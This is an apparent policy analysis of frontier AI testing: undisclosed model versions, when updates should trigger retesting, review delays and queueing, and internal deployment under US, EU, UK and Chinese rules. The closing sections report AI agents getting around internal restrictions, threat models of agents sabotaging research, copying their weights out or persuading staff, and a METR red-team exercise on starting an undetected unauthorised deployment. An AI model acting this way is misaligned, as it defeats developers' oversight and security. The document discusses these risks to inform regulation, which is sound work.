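Most providers publish a lot about safety, but outsiders can't connect it to the model they are using. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API offered dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't show which dated version produced the results. Disclosure was even worse for chatbots, as none of the seven providers with a chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running.

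Only Anthropic earned partial credit. It stated in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall marked this down because not all the figures come from the released model. Reporting the highest score is arguably right for a safety test, since it is the cautious choice, though a regulator might reasonably want the released model's score as well.

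A test of a model on its developer's own service may not cover the same model when another company hosts it. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon listed the model for another 143 days.

The study measures what providers disclose, not how often they make silent changes, which outsiders would struggle to count. Its findings also apply more to the public than to governments, because CAISI or UK AISI could ask for exact version identifiers as a condition of testing instead of relying on a system card. Outside researchers have a harder task, partly because six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or contain clauses on competing products that could be read as restricting it.

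The gap is also technically avoidable. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a short code computed from its files. The code changes if the files do, so a tester who recorded it can later confirm that the served model is identical. A hash of the weights alone would not reflect a new instruction or filter, so a useful record would have to cover those too. With such a record, a test can be traced to the version tested even if the model changes often.

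### A certified driver and an uncertified update

Ordinary software has already had a major failure of this kind. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Its Falcon product watches for signs of attack using a component called a sensor, part of which is a driver in the kernel, the most trusted level of Windows. An ordinary program can fail and restart, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

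The driver was certified under a program run by Microsoft's Windows Hardware Quality Labs, and CrowdStrike submits each new version of the sensor to that program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) lists some of the checks, including code analysis and fuzzing, which means feeding software odd inputs to see whether it breaks. Between certified versions, CrowdStrike also sent out small files that defined the suspicious behavior the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code. The certification tests used whichever files were current at the time, and later files went to customers without a new certificate.

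In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. Its definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every test rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The first rules sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a new file containing a rule that needed a particular value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file because it was also built for 21 values. On customers' machines, the list had no 21st value, so the sensor read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages, so it had no chance to see crashes in a small first group and stop the release before it reached everyone else.

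The crash involved both a fault in CrowdStrike's certified driver and an uncertified file that exposed it. SecurityWeek attributed the crash to the outside content rather than the driver, but Microsoft examined the crash reports and confirmed that the bad memory read happened in the driver. The fault had been there for months. Certification had missed it and did not cover the kind of change that would trigger it.

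An AI model's standing instructions, tools and filter settings are in much the same position as those files. A developer can change them without touching the weights and call the changes configuration, so a law that requires a new test only when the weights change would not cover them. A model can also have an ability that tests don't reveal until someone gives it the right tool.

The outage doesn't prove that every update needs a certificate. CrowdStrike sends out these files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and waiting for certification would leave customers exposed. The company adopted much lighter remedies. It added a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of the list, began testing each new rule before release, and now sends rules to successively larger groups. The comparison with AI is also limited, because everybody notices when a computer crashes,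 but if a model becomes more likely to help with a dangerous pathogen, the change may go unnoticed until someone asks for that help.

### Who decides what counts as material

Supporters of testing can reply that only material changes need a new test, so fixing a typo in a menu would not require another biology evaluation. But it is hard to decide which changes are material, and the American state laws largely leave that decision to the developer.

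California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

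New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same phrase and also leaves it undefined. It requires a slightly fuller explanation than California's law, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the question, rather than how the developer "approaches" it. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

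Letting developers write the definition makes some sense, because they know how their models work and a legislature's wording would soon be out of date. But a precise definition gives the state something to enforce, so developers have a reason to stay vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell what a company had promised or whether it had kept the promise. The study assessed documents rather than conduct, so a low score doesn't show that a company behaves carelessly, but these are the documents SB 53 relies on.

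Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". The proposal has the same gap as the state laws.

A model's version number doesn't reliably show whether it needs new tests. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, was numbered like a modest revision, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity on the company's internal scale (Fortune, 2026). A watchdog group claimed that the release had broken SB 53, but OpenAI disputed this.

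### Triggers based on risk, computing and time

A developer that signs the European code of practice must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools and more computing power per answer. If the update is needed because of a change the developer made, the developer must finish the new assessment before putting that change on the market. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

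Under this approach, the need to retest depends on the argument for releasing the model rather than on any particular component. OpenAI has adopted it in the framework it wrote to meet the code. For each model, it documents why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. If a company justified a release by saying the model could not use a browser, giving it one would be an obvious reason to reassess the model. The developer still judges whether a change is material, but it has committed in advance to some of the reasons for deciding that it is.

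The code also lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been fully assessed. Roughly, the new model must do no better than the old one on quick benchmarks for the risk in question, and the developer must know of no difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk. This provision suits cheaper versions of a flagship model, such as GPT-6 Sol and Luna. But it can miss differences the developer hasn't noticed. For example, benchmarks of ability would not have revealed the loss of refusals that SecureBio found in the first GPT-6.2 variant.

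The European Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold instead. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. A developer's later work on its own model counts as part of the same model's life. Computing is easier to measure than risk, and a company can work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and misses many changes made around a model, such as giving it a browser, which may require no training. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that laws may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities to decide which models they cover, since dangerous models may take less computing to train.

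Developers have tried combining triggers. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model qualified if it had a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. The policy's replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February 2026 and has separate provisions on the scope and timing of what it calls Risk Reports.

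OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses more on how people will use a model. It covers significant changes in deployment, such as adding major features or publishing the weights, if an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies as a result.

Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the kind of change. A marked rise in capability, a significant change in refusals or a new dangerous ability would trigger a full evaluation. If the model's answers to a large set of prompts drifted beyond a set amount, the developer would update its documents. If the developer changed an instruction, filter, tool, routing rule or computing budget, it would record the change publicly within a fixed period. They don't specify the thresholds. The scheme is meant for hosted models and would need more work to cover altered copies of open-weight ones.

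### Eight changes in one year

A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates how differently these rules work. Its developer assesses it fully and releases it on 12 January. At launch it refuses 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. The developer then makes eight changes, including two rounds of fine-tuning and a large training run in November. Each round of fine-tuning uses 0.5% of the compute used to train the original model. The November run uses 10% and improves Heron's abilities as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would.

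| Change | Refusals afterwards | State laws | European code | Fourfold rise or six months | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February: bolder standing instructions | 96% | Unlikely | Possibly | No | Record |
| 16 March: fine-tuning on customer feedback | 94% | Unlikely | Possibly | No | Update documents |
| 20 April: web browser and code tools | 94% | Possibly | Probably | No | Record |
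| 18 May: compressed copy replaces the original | 92% | Unlikely | Possibly | No | Update documents |
| 22 June: three times the computing per answer | 92% | Possibly | Probably | No | Record |
| 27 July: second round of fine-tuning | 90% | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes | Update documents |
| 14 September: looser biology filter | 87% | Possibly | Possibly | No | Record |
| 2 November: large training run and a new name | 87% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full evaluation |

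The entries for the state laws are guesses, because the answer depends on the developer's own definition. The last column assumes that a fall in refusals is significant if it is at least five percentage points between versions. It also assumes that fine-tuning and compression change Heron's answers enough to require new documents.

Only the November run clearly requires a new assessment or report under all four rules in the table. None of the changes reach the Commission's one-third threshold. Even if another company had made all of them, the added training would come to 11% of the original. The browser and code tools may help an attacker more than both rounds of fine-tuning combined, but a rule based on training would not cover them because they involve no training.

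Under the six-month trigger, an assessment is due on 12 July, two weeks before the second round of fine-tuning. The timing is a coincidence, since the assessment would be due even if the developer had cancelled that round. The European code's six-month update would be due at about the same time. A fixed deadline is crude, but nobody has to decide whether a change was important enough to require a new test.

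### When small changes add up

Any trigger that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a large decline that happens in small steps. No single change to Heron lowers its refusal rate by more than three percentage points, so a five-point trigger never goes off. Even though the developer follows the rule, the share of dangerous requests that Heron fails to refuse rises from 2% at launch to 13% by September.

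The obvious fix is to compare each version with the last one that had a full test. Heron would then need a new test in May, when refusals fall to 92%, six points below the launch figure. If the May test set a new baseline, Heron would need another test in September, after refusals fell five more points. Standards would still fall if the testers accepted a slightly worse model each time, but a fixed minimum would prevent that. If Heron had to refuse at least 95% of the requests, it would already have fallen below the minimum after the March fine-tuning.

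California's law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold for a frontier model, so a series of modest updates can push a model over that threshold. The law has no similar rule for deciding whether a series of updates, taken together, has substantially modified a model that it already covers.

Changes that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. A browser may be of little use to a model that gives up after a few steps, and so may a larger computing budget without a browser, but a model with both could carry out a long attack. Testing every combination is impractical, because eight changes that can each be switched on or off independently produce 256 versions. But Heron's developer sold only nine versions, counting the one at launch. A tester can examine the whole product as it stands on a given date without working out what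 each change contributed. Real developers sell more variants than this, including special ones for trusted customers, but still far fewer than they could build.

If the set of test requests is fixed, developers may train their models to do well on it while behavior elsewhere gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests from time to time or giving private tests to qualified outsiders, though they don't expect either to remove the problem completely.

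A workable rule would probably combine several of these triggers. The developer would run automated tests on every version, compare the results with the last full test and with a fixed minimum, and keep a dated record of every change to the system around the weights. The testers would return if the model gained new tools or became much more capable, or if six months passed without a full test. The developer and testers could also agree beforehand which changes need no new approval, as medical device makers and their regulators do with change control plans. Repeat tests could often be narrow. When OpenAI supplied its updated GPT-6.2 variant, testers needed to check only whether the model would again refuse to help evade DNA screening.

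## How long review takes compared with how often models ship

Even a narrow repeat test takes time, and critics say government review is too slow or unpredictable for products that companies replace every few weeks or months. Dates from 2026 allow a rough check of this claim, although far more is known about releases than about reviews.

OpenAI's flagship models show how often one company ships. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the gaps were 77, 56 and 75 days. OpenAI also made smaller changes in between. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplementary OpenAI system card, explains that on 6 August, four weeks after the model's public launch, the company put new versions of it into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool.

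It is harder to find out how long the testers had. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes sections on cyber tests by CAISI and UK AISI, and its card for GPT-5.6 includes one on UK AISI's alignment tests. These sections confirm that the agencies tested the models, but not whether a test took two days or two months. Information from the American side has become scarcer. Days after President Trump signed his June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

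The table compares the periods with known dates, and the limits that officials wrote down, with the shortest and longest gaps between OpenAI's flagships.

| Period | Days | Share of a 56-day gap | Share of a 77-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | 13 | 23% | 17% |
| SecureBio's private test of GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 | 32% | 23% |
| Maximum government access in the June order | 30 | 54% | 39% |
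| Maximum government access in the May draft | 90 | 161% | 117% |

A review can take longer than the gap between releases without making releases less frequent, as long as the government can examine several models at once. A 90-day review would then delay each model by up to 90 days, so customers would get it at about the time its developer had finished the next one. People who use these models to find and fix security flaws would also be working with older models.

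### From 90 days to 30

The 90-day limit comes from the draft executive order that leaked in May, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full. Technology companies wanted 14 days, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

Trump was due to sign the draft order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). In the same article, Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who once advised a Senate committee on AI policy, called testing the most capable models before release a "reasonable idea" but said it could greatly reduce innovation and speed if it took too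 long.

Accounts of who changed Trump's mind differ. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that David Sacks spoke to him the night before and argued that companies already cooperated with the government, that a review could help China catch up, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. The Washington Post reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called to talk him out of it, but according to The Standard, Musk denied this, as did Zuckerberg's company, Meta. Conservatives were split, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

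The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the review limit to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. The clause ruling out compulsory licensing is identical in the draft and the final order. The important change for a developer planning a launch was therefore the shorter limit, because a 30-day review, unlike a 90-day one, fits between two flagship releases.

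The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the delay before a public launch could still exceed 30 days, because the public usually gets a model only after the trusted partners have had access. De Mooy adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out.

How long a review takes also depends on how much help the testers need. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies. By May, the official said, agencies felt ready to test a model themselves. They got a chance to do so within weeks.

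### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to Axios's source, officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

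OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders. OpenAI also reported that the model fell short of the "Critical" level of cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

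CAISI then carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad launch, and the public got the models on 9 July.

Officials were involved for longer than the thirteen-day preview. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had been working with them on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Commerce Department issued its directive on those models on 12 June, so at least 25 days passed between OpenAI's first contact with officials and the 7 July decision. Much of that time probably overlapped with OpenAI's own work, since the company spent several weeks before the preview attacking and repairing its safeguards.

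Sam Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the extra two weeks made the model safer. Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next round to go more smoothly. The review of GPT-5.6 was fairly quick, and critics complained more that nobody could understand it than that it took too long.

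### A licence in all but name

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this complaint on the day the preview began. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, he argued that the order had created a licensing system in practice and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought even the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

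Unclear requirements also slow reviews. A company that knows the standard can run the necessary tests while it is still building the model. Without a clear standard, it has to wait for officials' questions and answer them as they arrive, and neither side can tell how much work remains.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system and bases his case on the sequence of events. Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited launch, and in July it waited for what Axios described as a green light. Conner thinks the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. He adds that with secret rules, a president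 could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a rival in which his family had invested.

Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a model. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

The administration rejects the description. A spokeswoman defended the order as a "common-sense approach", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, and a White House official later told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official was right about the order, which did not require OpenAI to wait. But the controls on Anthropic were compulsory and only two weeks old, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could refuse without consequences. Lutnick also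 wanted every relevant agency to have "approved" the model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies need no approval.

A written framework might have settled some of this. The order gave officials 60 days to design one, and a White House official said they had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the administration did not publish it, and in October Conner listed the questions this left open, including whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

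### Several governments in turn

In September, the US Office of the National Cyber Director had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official justified it by saying that "they're American companies", and claimed that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

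If the companies complied, UK AISI would have lost its chance to test these models before release. The White House dropped the request after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Telegraph reported this on 11 October, and The Straits Times carried Reuters' account the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

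Releases are delayed much longer when agencies test one after another than when they test at the same time. If two agencies each need 20 days, the developer waits 20 days if they test together and 40 if the second has to wait for the first. A third agency testing in turn would make it 60 days, longer than the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Agencies can only test at the same time if their governments trust each other with unreleased models, or at least don't object.

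The September episode also contributed to a British debate about whether testing should be compulsory. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in British AI policy. These include having no legal power to get access to models and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. The committee praised UK AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models.

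Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview on 6 December. He argued that the United States and China develop most frontier models, so Britain could lose access to them if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) notes that his remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and from MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

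The committee also recognises that most advanced models come from companies outside British jurisdiction, and it calls for an international convention as well as domestic law. A British law might add no delay if it required companies to let UK AISI test alongside the Americans, but requiring a separate British approval after the American review would give companies a reason to launch in Britain last.

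### Filing in China

China's filing system shows that a slow process can still handle many products. A company applies through the internet regulator's office in its province. Under technical requirements from February 2024, it must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a random sample of 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses the questions it should refuse without refusing ordinary ones.

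Officials also test the models. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese company as saying that the company had failed at first, for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. Even so, the regulator counted 238 new filings in 2024, bringing the total to 302. To complete that many slow reviews, officials must have been reviewing many models at once.

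Under this system, a business that builds an application on an already registered model can use a simpler local registration. After an important update, the technical requirements call for the company to carry out another safety assessment itself, so the filing hinders frequent updates less than a full official review of each version would. American and British testers can't copy the process directly, because checking thousands of short answers for forbidden content is much easier to divide among offices than a long test of whether a model can break into a network.

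### A hypothetical queue

When testers are scarce, a model can wait longer for a review than the review itself takes. Suppose a government has one team that reviews models one at a time, in the order they arrive, and takes 20 days for each. Suppose also that developers submit their models at random times through the year.

Let S be the review time and ρ the share of the year the team is busy. When a new model arrives, there is a probability of ρ that the team is already testing something, and that review has S/2 days left on average. The new model must also wait for any others in line. The number in line is, on average, the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, W. Each of those models needs S days, and the arrival rate multiplied by S is ρ, so they add ρW days. This gives W = ρS/2 + ρW, which rearranges to:

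W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

With twelve models a year, the team has 240 days of work and is busy 66% of the time. The average wait for a review to start is about 19 days. With sixteen models, the team is busy 88% of the time and the average wait rises to about 71 days.

| Models a year | Share of the year the team is busy | Average wait before review | Average time from submission to result |
|---|---|---|---|
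| 8 | 44% | 8 days | 28 days |
| 12 | 66% | 19 days | 39 days |
| 14 | 77% | 33 days | 53 days |
| 16 | 88% | 71 days | 91 days |
| 17 | 93% | 136 days | 156 days |

Going from twelve models a year to sixteen adds a third to the work but makes the wait almost four times as long, because a busier team has fewer free days to catch up after several models arrive close together. At sixteen models a year, developers would wait about as long as the May draft allowed, even though the testers need only 20 days with each model.

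If the government hired a second team and each team took eight of the sixteen models, the average wait would fall from 71 days to 8. It would fall further if both teams drew from a single queue. The government could instead keep one team and cut each test from 20 days to 15. The average wait would then be about 14 days, and the wait and test together would take about 29, almost the same as the 28 days with two teams, but every model would get a shorter test. Staffing can therefore matter more than the length of the test, especially when the team is nearly always busy.

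The real workload could easily be larger than in this example. OpenAI's last three flagships came out an average of 69 days apart, or about five a year. If all five developers with CAISI agreements released at that pace, they would submit about 26 flagships a year. Reviewing them at 20 days each would take 527 days, so one team would fall further behind every year. Two teams would be busy 72% of the time. These figures leave out cheaper versions and updates.

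The example leaves out factors that could shorten or lengthen the wait. Developers could shorten it by booking reviews in advance, and an agency could move a dangerous model to the front of the queue or borrow staff from elsewhere. But some reviews would take much longer than others, which lengthens queues, and launches come in clusters. If three models like those of 22 September reached a single idle team on the same day, one review would start at once, another would wait 20 days and the last would wait 40.

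### Ways to shorten the wait

Supporters of testing reply that a government can do much of its testing while the developer is still doing its own, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The review then delays the launch only if it continues after the developer would otherwise have finished. But the testers spend part of their time on versions that will never be released, so they also need to check the final one. Testing in parallel also doesn't add testers, so a developer facing a 71-day wait in the hypothetical queue would have to submit its model more than two months before it was ready.

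A fixed deadline makes the delay predictable. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period. When it ends, the developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. The review would produce one of a few defined results, such as permission to proceed or a limited launch, along with written reasons.

A deadline works badly if the agency is short of staff. If a 30-day limit starts when the developer submits its model, many of the models in a 71-day queue would be released before anyone had tested them. If the limit starts when testing begins, the developer still has to wait in the queue. A legislature that sets a deadline therefore needs to decide when the limit starts and pay for enough testers to meet it.

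Published criteria would answer Ball's complaint. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, for which the government published thresholds such as key lengths but kept its assessment methods secret. The government could also publish the kinds of cyber capability that make a model subject to review. A developer could then predict whether its model would need review and prepare the evidence. The exact test questions would still have to stay secret.

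The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests bringing in outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. At present the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so there is no independent check for mistakes. The paper accepts that another assessor would take more time and money, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The change would shorten the wait for developers if the centres took over some of the testing, but it would add a step if they only reviewed the agencies' work afterwards.

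Finally, supporters can keep the queue short by covering few models. Sacks insisted that the June order apply only to advanced models, and the August framework covers only closed ones, whose developers keep control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). In the hypothetical queue, removing four of the sixteen models would save each of the others more than seven weeks. But leaving out open-weight models means that they skip review, even though a developer cannot withdraw them after release.

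## Internal use, limited previews and the moment of deployment

A rule that requires testing before deployment has to define deployment. According to the third premise of the software argument, an AI model has no single moment of deployment. For example, OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra before customers could, so a legislature has to decide whose use counts as deployment.

### Five moments that could count

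A law could attach a test to any of five moments, each of which brings a new risk:

1. First use by staff. The model leaves the isolated setting in which researchers trained it and starts doing ordinary work, often with access to the company's code and messages.
2. Use in the company's own AI research. The model helps to design, train or test its successors, so a fault in it could affect them too.
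3. Access for selected partners. People outside the company use the model for the first time, on conditions the company sets.
4. Public access. Anyone can sign up, including people who intend harm.
5. Publication of the weights. Anyone can copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

The first two moments can coincide, and many models never reach the fifth. Together the first two make up internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system must also be doing useful work, which distinguishes deployment from development.

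The model that staff use may differ a good deal from the one the public gets. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems on the company's servers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Testing the public version can therefore miss much of the risk from the internal one.

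### Which moment the laws use

Most of the main laws and proposals attach their heaviest duties to the moment when someone outside the company gets the model:

| Law or framework | Event that triggers the main duty | What applies to internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing the model on the market | Probably covered, but the detailed model report is due only at market launch |
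| California's SB 53 | Access for a third party | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | Access for a third party | The same summaries, and large developers must register |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Access outside the developer's custody | Developers must supply material on request, but the ban on deployment does not apply |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access for trusted partners | Nothing compulsory, since the scheme is voluntary |
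| China's interim measures | Launch of a public service | Nothing, since the measures cover services to the public |

The premise is weak for the last three moments on the list, because outside access is a fairly clear event. A company knows when it gives the first customer a login or puts the weights online. The choice between these moments still matters, because a law that applied only at public access would let a company sell its model to hundreds of "partners" for months without testing it. The two state laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill mostly close this gap, because giving a single outside user access can be enough for them to apply.

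It is much harder to say when internal use begins. The EU's law covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but its duties for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through a recital, an explanatory passage in the law, which treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Under this reading, which nobody has yet tested, the law would cover most models that staff use for real work. The law exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption would cover using a model to speed up development of commercial models.

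California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither state defines "extensively", which could refer to how many staff use the model, how many hours they use it or how much the company relies on its work.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment does not cover internal use, but a company that used a very large model only for its own research would arguably still have to take part in the testing programme. However, officials can demand code and weights only from developers they know about, and they may have no reason to request them for a model that never leaves the company. New York's register would list large developers for the state, but not the models they run internally.

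Kwon and Casper's main finding is that the laws are written for products that change in distinct releases, or rely on scheduled reports to catch changes, but an internal system can change every day. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do considerably more, but if the company judged each change minor, none triggered a new disclosure. The next quarterly report gives the state only a summary, without the underlying test data. By then, staff may also have copied the system and adapted the copies for different jobs.

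Kwon and Casper compare legal texts and do not measure how quickly internal systems change, so the problem may be worse at some companies than at others. But their reasoning reverses part of the software argument, because it suggests that the version on sale may be the easiest to test. Customers who build products on a model want it to stay the same, which gives its developer a reason to keep public versions stable that does not apply to internal ones.

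One proposed remedy is to base duties on how a company uses a system. A rule could apply once the company relies on the system for important work, connects it to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria are close to the risk, but a regulator would depend on the company to report its use honestly. Another option is to apply the duties once the company has used a set total of computing to run a model. That threshold is harder to evade, but harmless work can take a lot of computing and dangerous work only a little.

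### Risks that begin before release

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argues that a model can be dangerous before its public release. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse a version without safeguards. An AI agent with broad access could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. Some of this could happen during training. A test in the last weeks before launch comes too late to prevent earlier harm, and outsiders may not even know that the model exists. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, by comparison, have to take precautions from the start of their work.

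METR has since studied models that only their developers were using. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one part of that work, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. The tester had to imagine being a malicious version of Claude, the company's model, and work out how to start an unauthorised AI deployment without getting caught. This kind of exercise tests the company's permissions and monitoring as well as the model, and testers could not do it through the ordinary product.

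During 2026, developers disclosed incidents in which their own agents got around restrictions before any public release, and OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one new model as a result. It then rebuilt the safeguards to check whole sequences of actions, because each step can seem acceptable even when the outcome is not. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute proposed working with developers on new technical practices but did not ask for compulsory rules.

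A single test at launch is a poor way to deal with theft, sabotage and misuse by insiders, all of which can happen earlier. Opponents of testing can use this to argue that a government check at launch comes too late, but it is at least as much a reason to move the check earlier as to drop it. Testing the safeguards just before public access still makes sense for some risks, because criminals who want help with a cyber-attack usually have to wait until they can get an account.

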